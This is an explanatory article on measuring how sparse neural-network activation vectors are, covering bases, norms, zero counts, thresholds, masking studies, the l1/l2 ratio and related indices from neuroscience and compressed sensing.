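# Measuring how sparse neural activations are in a chosen basis

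## Activation vectors, bases and the idea of sparsity

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers. A list is, loosely, sparse when a few of its entries account for most of its size. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks care about sparsity because a handful of large entries is much easier to explain than thousands of middling ones. Whether a list counts as sparse depends on how one measures sparsity and on the directions along which one reads the numbers.

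A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. Given those inputs, each neuron produces one number, and the list of these n numbers is the layer's activation vector, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a separate activation vector for every token.

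Most of today's language models are transformers, and one of the two main places where researchers measure their activation vectors is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each token enters the model as a vector. An attention layer applies a linear map to the current vectors, uses the result to move information between tokens, and adds its output back to the vectors. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward block) then processes each token's vector separately, also starting with a linear map and adding its output back. This pair of layers repeats many times. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added.

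The other place is inside the MLP layer. A linear map takes the residual stream to a layer of neurons, typically four times as wide as the stream. A nonlinearity then acts on each neuron separately, and a second linear map returns the result to the stream's width. The MLP activations are the values after the nonlinearity and before the second map, so each entry is the output of one neuron. An entry of the residual stream is not the output of a neuron in this sense, because no nonlinearity acts on the stream itself.

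### Bases and rotations

A vector is an arrow in space, and its entries are its coordinates along a chosen set of directions, called a basis. For MLP activations, the obvious choice is the neuron basis, which has one direction per neuron, so each coordinate is one neuron's output. Other bases are possible. If the directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the basis is orthonormal, and the vector's coordinate along each direction is its dot product with that direction, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

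Take four neurons and the activation vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Now read the same vector along these four directions instead:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each of the new basis vectors has length 1, and any two are at right angles. The dot product of (1, 0, 0, 0) with each of them is ½, so the vector's coordinates in the new basis are (½, ½, ½, ½). Its length is still √(¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 1. The vector is the same, but it now has four active entries instead of one. Conversely, a vector with coordinates (½, ½, ½, ½) in the neuron basis has a single active entry in the new basis.

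A change from one orthonormal basis to another is a rotation (a term that here includes reflections). It preserves all lengths and angles and can always be undone. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a two-neuron example to show why this matters for interpreting neurons. Suppose a network stores two properties of its input, one on each neuron. After a 45-degree rotation (strictly a reflection in their example), both neurons respond to both properties. Each neuron now looks muddled on its own, but the two directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement.

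### Norms, energy and a working idea of sparsity

The l1 and l2 norms are two common measures of a vector's size. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. The l2 norm is ordinary length, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). The sum of squares, x₁² + … + xₙ², is the vector's energy, and a coordinate's share of the energy is its squared entry divided by that sum.

In the example above, the rotation raises the l1 norm from 1 to 2 and leaves the l2 norm at 1. The energy also stays at 1, but it is now split equally among four coordinates instead of being concentrated in one. In general, a rotation can change how a vector's energy is distributed across coordinates, but not the total.

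Squaring gives large entries much more weight. In a vector with one entry of 10 and ninety-nine entries of 0.1, the large entry supplies about half of the l1 norm (10 out of 19.9) but 99 percent of the energy (100 out of 100.99).

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, describe a representation as intuitively sparse when a small number of coefficients contains a large proportion of the energy. They were writing about signal processing, but the idea applies directly to activation vectors, with coordinates in place of coefficients. This is only a working definition because it doesn't specify how small the number or how large the proportion must be. They compare fifteen formulas that make the idea precise in different ways. One uses the l1 and l2 norms, and the ratio of l1 to l2 grows as a fixed amount of energy spreads over more coordinates.

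### Sparse for an input, sparse for a neuron

So far we have considered one vector, which comes from one input. Interpretability researchers usually have thousands of inputs, and "sparse" can then mean two things. Per-input sparsity, which neuroscientists call population sparseness, means that few neurons are active on a given input. Per-neuron sparsity, or lifetime sparseness, means that a given neuron is active on few inputs. Ngiam, Koh and colleagues describe both in *Sparse Filtering* using a single grid of activations, and a made-up grid of five neurons and four inputs is enough to show how they differ.

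| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Neuron E | A's share of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96% |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96% |

Neuron A holds 96 percent of the energy in each row, which makes the rows look very sparse, but it has the same value for every input. The four inputs differ only in neurons B to E, which share the remaining 4 percent. Replacing every zero in the table with a 2 makes all four vectors identical, (10, 2, 2, 2, 2), so the inputs can't be told apart, yet A still holds 86 percent of the energy in each row.

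Conversely, if all five neurons fired equally on input 1 and stayed at zero on the others, every neuron would be selective, but the activation vector for input 1 would be spread as evenly as possible.

One formula can serve for both kinds of sparsity, depending on which way one runs it through the grid. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a study of artificial visual stimuli, uses a measure from the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant. For n non-negative responses r₁, …, rₙ, not all zero, it is

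S = (1 − (Σrᵢ)² / (n Σrᵢ²)) / (1 − 1/n),

which is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Along any row of the table, S is 0.90. Down the column for neuron A it is 0, and down each of the other columns it is 1. In real coding schemes the two readings can also come apart: *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling paper on the visual cortex, describes them as surprisingly poorly correlated for some schemes.

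Ngiam and colleagues were training networks to produce sparse features, and wanted to rule out the degenerate solution in which the same features, like neuron A, are always active. They therefore divided each feature by its l2 norm across all the examples before looking at any single example. In the table, this changes A's entries from 10 to 0.5 and the 2s to 1s. Input 1 becomes (0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0), and neuron B, which picks out input 1, now accounts for 80 percent of the input's energy.

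Trained language models contain coordinates like A. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked in the last layer of eight models for coordinates whose median value, over 50,000 passages of text, falls among the most extreme 1 percent of all values in the layer. The model pythia-12b has 36 of them out of 5,120. Setting those 36 to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, whereas zeroing as many random coordinates made almost no difference. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the coordinates mostly push the model towards common words such as "the". So a coordinate that is large on most inputs can matter for the model's predictions and still be a poor guide to what distinguishes any one input.

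A more extreme version appears only at certain tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found entries of about 2,000 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude is about 0.2. The square of one such entry is about a hundred million times the square of a median one, so an activation vector that contains it will look almost perfectly sparse on any measure that uses energy. These entries sit in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly vary with the text, so replacing them with their averages left the model's performance unchanged, but setting them to zero made it collapse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in the newer Qwen3-4B, the whole vector at such a token points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

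A simple measure of a neuron's sparsity is the fraction of tokens on which its output is positive. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports this fraction for 400 MLP neurons in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The median neuron was positive on 7.6 percent of tokens in the trained model, compared with 48 percent in a copy with random weights.

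### Why researchers want sparse descriptions

Researchers measure sparsity in the hope that they can interpret neurons one at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. They call such properties features, though they admit that the word is hard to define satisfactorily. If a network were like that, and only a few neurons were active on each image, researchers could explain what it did with an image by going through a short list of active neurons. They could also watch for a particular feature, or change its value and predict the effect.

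Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparsity alone doesn't prevent polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons.

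Part of the trouble may be that the neuron basis is the wrong one to read. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training makes its directions differ from random ones. The neuron basis is privileged for MLP activations because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, a ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector can have coordinates (0, √2), which a ReLU leaves unchanged.

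The residual stream has no such step. Rotating it, and rotating every weight matrix that touches it to match, would give a model that behaves identically, setting aside a small complication from normalisation. If its axes are arbitrary, a feature should point in a random direction and put roughly 1/√d of its magnitude on each of the d coordinates. With d = 4, the vector (½, ½, ½, ½) is an exact example. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) derives this estimate, which is about 1/36 per coordinate for the paper's 1,280-dimensional model, and then shows that trained models depart from it.

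Even a well-chosen basis is limited, because n dimensions have room for only n directions at right angles. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. The smallest example, from Shi and colleagues, stores two features in a single number h. The first feature adds 1 to h when it is present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on one input in 400 if each is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the other. It therefore depends on the features being rare. Superposition differs from the earlier 45-degree rotation, which made both neurons polysemantic but kept the feature directions at right angles. Another rotation can undo that mixing, but no rotation can give each of 1,000 features its own axis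 in a space of 500 dimensions.

The main tool for that situation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sparse sums of directions from a large set. Its first half computes a coefficient for every direction, using a linear map and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. The second half multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. In Bricken and colleagues' version, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the l1 norm of the coefficients. The l1 penalty drives most coefficients to zero on any given input. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

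Researchers now apply the method to much larger models. Google's Gemma Scope 2, described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), includes SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. Unlike a rotated basis, an SAE with more directions than dimensions can express the same activation vector as a sum of those directions in infinitely many ways, and the sparsity penalty favours one of them. Shi and colleagues call the coefficients "latents" rather than features because researchers are trying to find out whether they match anything the network itself uses.

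## Why counting zeros fails for dense vectors

The simplest way to measure sparsity is to count the entries in an activation vector that are not exactly zero. This number is written l0 and called the zero count, a name that is a little misleading because the count leaves out the zeros. For a vector with n entries, it ranges from 0 to n, and a low count means the vector is sparse. Papers on efficient language models usually report the percentage of zeros instead, so a layer with "90 percent sparsity" has zeros in 90 percent of its entries.

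### Layers that output exact zeros

Counting zeros works when some part of the network produces exact zeros. A ReLU does, because it turns every negative input into 0. An SAE whose encoder ends in a ReLU does too, which is why researchers routinely describe an SAE by its average number of nonzero coefficients per token.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted the nonzero MLP activations in transformers with ReLUs. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, about half of the activations were nonzero before training, as expected when random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, an average of 3.0 percent were nonzero, or roughly 92 neurons per token, although the training objective did not reward zeros. In the trained image model ViT-B/16, the average was 6.3 percent.

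A low count could also arise if the same few neurons fired on every token and the rest never fired. Li and colleagues checked this on about 410,000 tokens in T5's first layer. Every neuron fired at least occasionally, and about 93.5 percent fired on fewer than one token in ten.

ViT normally uses GELU, a smoother function than ReLU. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count nonzero entries. This change lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

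Some newer models still produce zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines two models that use a squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7 percent of the MLP activations were zero. In Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 99 percent zeros after adding a mild l1 penalty on the activations to the training loss, with negligible effect on performance.

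Zeros don't always mean that neurons are selective. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model and found that 94.8 percent of its activations were zero. But a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weights close to zero, which made them useless on every input. The zero count doesn't distinguish these dead neurons from neurons that are inactive on a particular token.

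Other models contain zeros by design, so counting them only recovers the sparsity the designers chose. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the largest values in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero, so that about 8 percent of the neurons are active. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) multiplies the MLP activations by a mask of ones and zeros that keeps k of the n entries, and defines sparsity as 1 − k/n.

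### Smooth nonlinearities and the residual stream

Most current language models have no ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind of gated MLP layer, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU layer applies two linear maps, G and U, to its input v, passes one result through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written ⊙):

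x = SiLU(Gv) ⊙ (Uv), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

For large positive z, SiLU is close to z. For negative z it is small, about −0.27 at z = −1, −0.03 at z = −5 and −0.0005 at z = −10. Apart from rounding, it is exactly zero only at z = 0. The same holds for GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the result as graded sparsity, in which small inputs shrink instead of disappearing.

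Lomeli and colleagues also trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU, and 0.0002 percent of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 94.8 percent with ReLU. Each MLP layer has 8,960 neurons, so there is about one exact zero per 56 activation vectors. The number of nonzero activations in a layer is therefore 8,960 for nearly every token.

The residual stream has no zeros for a different reason. Each coordinate is a running sum, which is zero only if the contributions cancel exactly. If the stream has 4,096 coordinates, the number of nonzero coordinates is 4,096 for practically every token.

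But the entries of a dense vector can differ greatly in magnitude. In *SparseLoRA*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the activations in layer 20 of LLaMA2-7B and found that the MLP activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian. Most of the entries are small compared with the largest few, but counting zeros doesn't capture this.

In a vector of n = 1000 entries, with one entry of 10 and 999 entries of 0.01, the large entry holds 99.9 percent of the energy, so the vector is very sparse by the working idea of sparsity. But all 1000 entries are nonzero, so counting zeros gives the same result as for a vector of 1000 equal nonzero entries. Hurley and Rickard object that the count treats an infinitesimally small value like a large one, and they call it completely inappropriate when there is noise. The count also can't guide an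 optimiser, because shrinking an entry from 0.01 to 0.001 doesn't change it.

### Thresholds and shares

The obvious fix is to ignore small entries, which requires a rule for what counts as small. The table shows four such rules applied to the example vector, each at two settings.

| What the rule counts | Setting | Count | Setting | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries above a fixed threshold | 0.02 | 1 | 0.005 | 1000 |
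| Entries above a fraction of the largest entry | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1000 |
| Fewest entries that hold a given share of the energy | 99.9% | 1 | 99.99% | 900 |
| Fewest entries that hold a given share of the l1 norm | 50% | 1 | 90% | 801 |

A fixed threshold is the weakest of these. Multiplying the whole vector by 10 doesn't change how its energy is distributed, but it raises the number of entries above the 0.02 threshold from 1 to 1000. This matters because activations can be on different scales in different layers. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, note that a single threshold for all layers is hard to choose. They also point out that the version common for ReLU models, which discards everything below a small positive number, would discard SiLU's negative outputs, some of which matter. Applying the threshold to absolute values fixes this, but a single threshold for all layers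 is still hard to choose.

Setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest entry makes the count unaffected by rescaling, but the threshold then depends on a single coordinate. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are about 10,000 times the median magnitude, so a threshold of one percent of the largest entry is a hundred times the median and excludes nearly everything else in the vector from the count. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested this rule for choosing which activations to keep, and in some settings it preserved accuracy less well than the alternatives.

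The share-of-energy measure comes closest to the working idea of sparsity. It counts the fewest entries whose squares add up to at least a chosen share of the vector's total sum of squares. The cut-off for counting an entry adapts to each vector and isn't set by any single entry, although a massive activation will still bring the count down to 1 or 2.

These counts need a baseline. In a long vector of independent Gaussian numbers, the largest 44 percent of the entries hold 90 percent of the energy. If the entries follow a Laplace distribution, the figure is 33 percent. So if a third of the neurons hold 90 percent of the energy, the activations are only modestly sparser than Gaussian noise.

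The choice of norm matters too. In the example, one entry is enough for 90 percent of the energy, but reaching 90 percent of the l1 norm takes 801 entries, because the 999 small entries add up to 9.99, almost as much as the large one. Both counts are valid, but they give different weight to the long tail of small values, and both require choosing a share. The squared ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm requires no such choice, and gives this vector an effective number of active entries of about 4.

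### Masking neurons and watching performance

Another approach is to measure how many entries can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. Szatkowski and colleagues keep just enough of a vector's largest entries to make up a fraction p of its l1 norm, and set the others to zero. They apply the same p in every layer, record the average share of entries removed, and test the model on nine tasks, such as answering science questions. Lowering p removes more entries. They define the model's critical sparsity as the highest share they can remove while it keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

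The table gives this figure, averaged over the tasks, for some models that have no ReLUs and have not been instruction-tuned. The input to an MLP layer is the residual stream after normalisation.

| Model | MLP activations | Input to the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 51% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44% | 28% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% | 42% |
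| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 54% |

These numbers say something useful about the models, but I would not read them as the sparsity of the vectors.

In a vector of Gaussian noise, the half of the entries with the smallest magnitudes holds only 7 percent of the energy. A network that tolerates small errors could lose that half without much harm, so a critical sparsity of 50 percent can occur even when the vector isn't sparse at all. Critical sparsity depends on both how concentrated the vector is and how robust the network is.

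The share of activations that can be removed also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked text over several steps, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 83 percent of the MLP activations on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 51 percent on one about resolving pronouns. The rule for choosing entries made little difference. They repeated the experiment on small Qwen2.5 models, using either shares of energy or a fixed number of entries per vector in place of shares of the l1 norm, and got very similar trade-offs between accuracy and sparsity.

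Luo and colleagues use a definition that looks at what each neuron does to the layer's output. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its vector of outgoing weights. They skip every neuron whose contribution has an l2 norm below some cut-off, and compute the resulting error as

‖sum of the skipped contributions‖₂ / ‖full output of the layer‖₂.

They hold this error equal across layers and raise it until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by 1 percent. The sparsity is the share of neurons skipped at that point. In their comparison, this method gave lower perplexity at a given sparsity than a fixed threshold or a fixed number of neurons per layer.

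Contributions also stay the same when a neuron is rescaled. If we multiply a neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network behaves exactly as before and the neuron's contribution is unchanged. But the neuron now accounts for far more of the activation vector's energy, so any threshold or share computed from that vector can change.

Counting zeros can also mislead in ReLU models. Using this method on one with 0.8 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found 61 percent fewer active neurons than the zero count gives, so most of the neurons with nonzero outputs contributed very little. Their ReLU models were always sparser than their SiLU models of the same size. More training data made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models denser.

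In one masking study, Szatkowski and colleagues find that larger models generally tolerate more masking. In the other, Luo and colleagues find almost no effect of size. These results may not conflict, because Luo and colleagues trained their own models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar proportions, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues compared released models of up to 32 billion parameters that differ in shape and training. Still, the difference in results makes it risky to compare sparsity figures from different studies.

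### When only a zero will do

For some purposes, most clearly skipping computation, a small number is no substitute for zero. A gated MLP layer uses three weight matrices of equal size. If a fraction s of the gate's outputs is exactly zero, the layer can skip that fraction of the work for the other two matrices, reducing its total work from 3 units to 3 − 2s. With 90 percent zeros, that is 1.2 units. An output of 0.01 saves no work unless we round it to zero and accept the error.

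The savings in practice are smaller. Lomeli and colleagues measured a 1.65-fold speedup on a CPU at 90 percent zeros. Graphics processors are built for dense arithmetic, and Cetin and colleagues had to write special code to make their very sparse models run up to 20.5 percent faster on them. Zeros also save memory during training. Zhu and colleagues store one bit per entry to mark which entries are nonzero, followed by the nonzero values. At 90 percent zeros, this shrinks 16-bit activations about sixfold without loss.

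Garrett Baker wanted zeros because he was looking for short circuits, which are descriptions of a network that involve few connections. He searched for rotations that would leave few connections between the coordinates of one layer and those of the next, and he measured each connection by a derivative, the rate at which one coordinate changes with another. If the derivative is zero at some input, a diagram of the network's behaviour on that input can leave the connection out. Many small derivatives are harder to ignore, because their effects can add up. Suppose the 1000 numbers in the example were the derivatives of one coordinate with respect to 1000 others. If all the others rose by the same small amount, the 999 weak connections would together have almost as much effect as the strong one.

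Baker objected to norms because they reward low numbers, when he wanted zeros. He instead minimised the sum of −1/(|a| + 0.1) over all entries a. An entry of 0 contributes −10, an entry of 0.1 contributes −5 and an entry of 1 contributes about −0.91. Shrinking an entry from 0.1 to 0 therefore lowers the total by 5, while shrinking one from 1 to 0.9 lowers it by only about 0.09. Either change would lower the l1 norm by 0.1. He reported that his penalty worked better than the norms at producing zeros.

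Even so, the penalty doesn't require exact zeros. An entry of 0.01 scores −9.09, 91 percent of the full reward, because the constant 0.1 acts as a soft threshold. Multiplying every entry by 100 turns the entries of 0.01 into entries of 1, which score only −0.91 each. This dependence on scale is tolerable in a search for short circuits, where one can cut the weakest connections afterwards and test whether the network still behaves the same. But as a measure of how sparse an activation vector is, the penalty has the same problem as a fixed threshold.

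## The ratio of the l1 and l2 norms

A sparsity measure for dense vectors shouldn't change when you rescale the whole vector, but the l1 norm does. Multiplying every entry by 0.1 divides the l1 norm by 10 but leaves each coordinate's share of the energy unchanged. A low l1 norm may therefore mean that the vector is concentrated in a few coordinates, or only that its entries are small.

The l1 norm's dependence on scale also causes trouble in training. When the loss of an SAE includes the l1 norm of its coefficients, making all the coefficients a little smaller lowers that part of the loss even if none of them reaches zero. The coefficients therefore come out too small, which makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Researchers call this shrinkage. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would also halve the l1 norm, but without changing the rebuilt vector. SAE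 training normally prevents this by holding each direction at length 1.

Dividing by the l2 norm removes the scale:

r = ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂ = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) / √(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

Multiplying x by a nonzero constant c multiplies both norms by |c|, so r does not change. Equivalently, r is the l1 norm of x after rescaling it to have l2 norm 1. In the four-neuron example, the rotation from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½) therefore raises r from 1 to 2. The ratio does not depend on the signs or order of the entries, and it is undefined for the zero vector.

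### The smallest and largest values

For any nonzero vector with n entries, r lies between 1 and √n. The lower bound comes from multiplying out the square of the l1 norm:

(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)² = (x₁² + … + xₙ²) + Σ |xᵢ||xⱼ|, where the last sum runs over all i ≠ j.

The first bracket on the right is the energy, ‖x‖₂², and the other terms can't be negative. So ‖x‖₁² ≥ ‖x‖₂², which means r ≥ 1. The two sides are equal only if every product |xᵢ||xⱼ| with i ≠ j is zero, which means exactly one entry is nonzero.

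The upper bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers a and b,

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (a₁² + … + aₙ²)(b₁² + … + bₙ²),

with equality only if one list is a multiple of the other. Setting aᵢ = |xᵢ| and bᵢ = 1 gives ‖x‖₁² ≤ ‖x‖₂² · n, so r ≤ √n. Equality requires |x₁|, …, |xₙ| to be a multiple of 1, …, 1, so all entries must have the same size. In this special case we can also check the inequality directly, because the gap between the two sides is a sum of squares:

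n‖x‖₂² − ‖x‖₁² = Σ (|xᵢ| − |xⱼ|)², where the sum runs over all pairs i < j.

### An effective number of active entries

A small change to the second proof links r to the zero count. Set bᵢ = 1 only where xᵢ is nonzero, and bᵢ = 0 elsewhere. The left side of the inequality is still ‖x‖₁², but the sum of the bᵢ² is now l0 instead of n. Hence

r² ≤ l0,

with equality when all the nonzero entries have the same size. If k entries are equal in size and the rest are zero, r² is exactly k.

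Lopes (2013), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposed r² as a replacement for the zero count. Compressed sensing reconstructs a long signal from a small number of measurements, and how many it needs depends on the signal's sparsity, which is usually unknown. Lopes interprets r² as the effective number of coordinates. When a vector has k large entries of similar size and the others are small enough, r² is close to k, and a slight change to the vector changes r² only slightly.

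There is a simple way to see why r² behaves like a count. Pick an entry at random, with probability proportional to its absolute value, and then pick again in the same way. The probability of picking the same entry twice is

Σ (|xᵢ| / ‖x‖₁)² = ‖x‖₂² / ‖x‖₁² = 1/r².

With k equal entries, this probability is 1/k. For the vector with one entry of 10 and 999 entries of 0.01, the large entry makes up about half of the l1 norm, so both picks land on it about a quarter of the time. Picking the same small entry twice is very unlikely, so the probability is about 1/4 and r² is about 4. The exact calculation is r² = 19.99² / 100.0999 ≈ 3.99.

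Four may seem a strange answer for a vector with one obviously dominant entry, but the other three come from the long tail. How much a tail should count is a choice, and Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, places r² in a family of effective numbers that make this choice differently. All of them start from the shares pᵢ = |xᵢ| / ‖x‖₁. The member of order q is

s_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

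with limits filling in the orders where the formula breaks down. Ecologists use the same family to count the effective number of species in a community from their relative abundances. The table gives four members for the example vector.

| Order q | What it amounts to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the zero count | 1000 |
| 1 | e raised to the entropy of the shares | 63 |
| 2 | r² | 4.0 |
| ∞ | the l1 norm divided by the largest entry | 2.0 |

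Higher orders give the tail less weight. Even the highest order gives 2 here instead of 1, because all four are based on shares of the l1 norm. If we use shares of the energy instead, order 2 gives the participation ratio, which is almost exactly 1 for this vector.

When a vector's entries fall off gradually, there is no obviously correct count of active entries. If 100 entries have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, r² is about 16. If they decline more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, …, 1/10, r² is about 67. Both vectors have 100 nonzero entries.

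Lopes (2013) also relates r² to the number of entries one has to keep. Suppose we keep the T largest entries and set the rest to zero, and measure the error as

(l1 norm of the discarded entries) / (√T · ‖x‖₂).

This quantity appears in the standard guarantees for compressed sensing. Lopes proves that an error of at most ε requires T ≥ r²/(1 + ε)². If n is at least 100, T ≥ 2r² log n is enough for an error of at most 1/3. For the example vector, these results put the T needed for an error of 1/3 between 3 and 56, and the actual number is 9. So r² is only a rough guide to how many entries to keep, but it applies to every nonzero vector.

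The effective number is never greater than the number of nonzero entries, and no continuous measure can serve as a useful upper bound on that count. An arbitrarily small change can make every zero in a vector nonzero, so a continuous function that is never below the number of nonzero entries and never above n must equal n everywhere.

### The same index in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had been using this quantity for years, divided by n. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, studied networks that store patterns of neural activity and recover a whole pattern from part of it. They defined the sparseness of a pattern as the square of the mean firing rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. Writing x₁, …, xₙ for the rates, which are never negative, this is

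a = (Σxᵢ / n)² / (Σxᵢ² / n) = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²) = r² / n.

If every active neuron fires at the same rate, a is the fraction of neurons that are active. It ranges from 1/n, when only one neuron is active, to 1, when all neurons fire equally. A low sparseness therefore means a sparse pattern, despite the name.

When active neurons fire at different rates, a is lower than the fraction of neurons that are active. In one distribution that Treves and Rolls analyse, some neurons are silent and the others have exponentially distributed rates, and a is exactly half the active fraction. An index of 0.2 could therefore mean that 20 percent of the neurons fire at the same rate or that 40 percent fire at exponentially distributed rates.

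They wanted this number because memory capacity depends on it. In their models, the maximum number of patterns a network can store per synapse grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)) as a becomes small. By that formula, reducing a from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit about fivefold. The exact shape of the rate distribution has a much smaller effect.

The index can also describe one neuron across many inputs. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed macaques 68 images, 23 of them faces, and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best other image. The index averaged 0.65, the same as for a neuron that responds equally to about 44 of the 68 images and not at all to the rest. That is hardly sparse, because it is close to the value for Gaussian noise, which *Creative destruction*,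 a simulation study of activity spreading through a mammalian brain's wiring, gives as 0.64.

But these neurons also fire when the screen is blank. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate and set negative results to zero, the average fell to 0.33, or about 22 images. Multiplying every rate by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, but adding or subtracting a constant does, so the choice of baseline can halve the effective number. Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the unsubtracted figure, partly because the next neuron in a network receives the absolute rate. The same choice comes up for artificial neurons whose resting output isn't zero.

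Later papers often reverse the index so that higher values mean sparser. The visual-cortex model in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* uses 1 − r²/n, which has a maximum of 1 − 1/n. Vinje and Gallant's measure S, which appeared earlier with the five-neuron grid, rescales this to (n − r²)/(n − 1), which ranges from 0 to 1.

### The Hoyer measure

The Hoyer measure does the same with r instead of r². It is the straight-line function of r that equals 0 at r = √n and 1 at r = 1. Such a function has to be proportional to √n − r to vanish at the first point, and dividing by √n − 1 makes it equal to 1 at the second:

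Hoyer measure = (√n − r) / (√n − 1).

This measure comes from Hoyer (2004), *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative data, such as a set of images, by adding a small number of non-negative components. Researchers hope that each component will be a recognisable part, such as a nose or an eye in pictures of faces, but this doesn't always happen. Hoyer got better decompositions by explicitly constraining the sparseness of the result.

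With four entries, √n − 1 is 1 and the measure is simply 2 − r, which makes it easy to check by hand.

| Vector | Zero count | r | r² | r²/n | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
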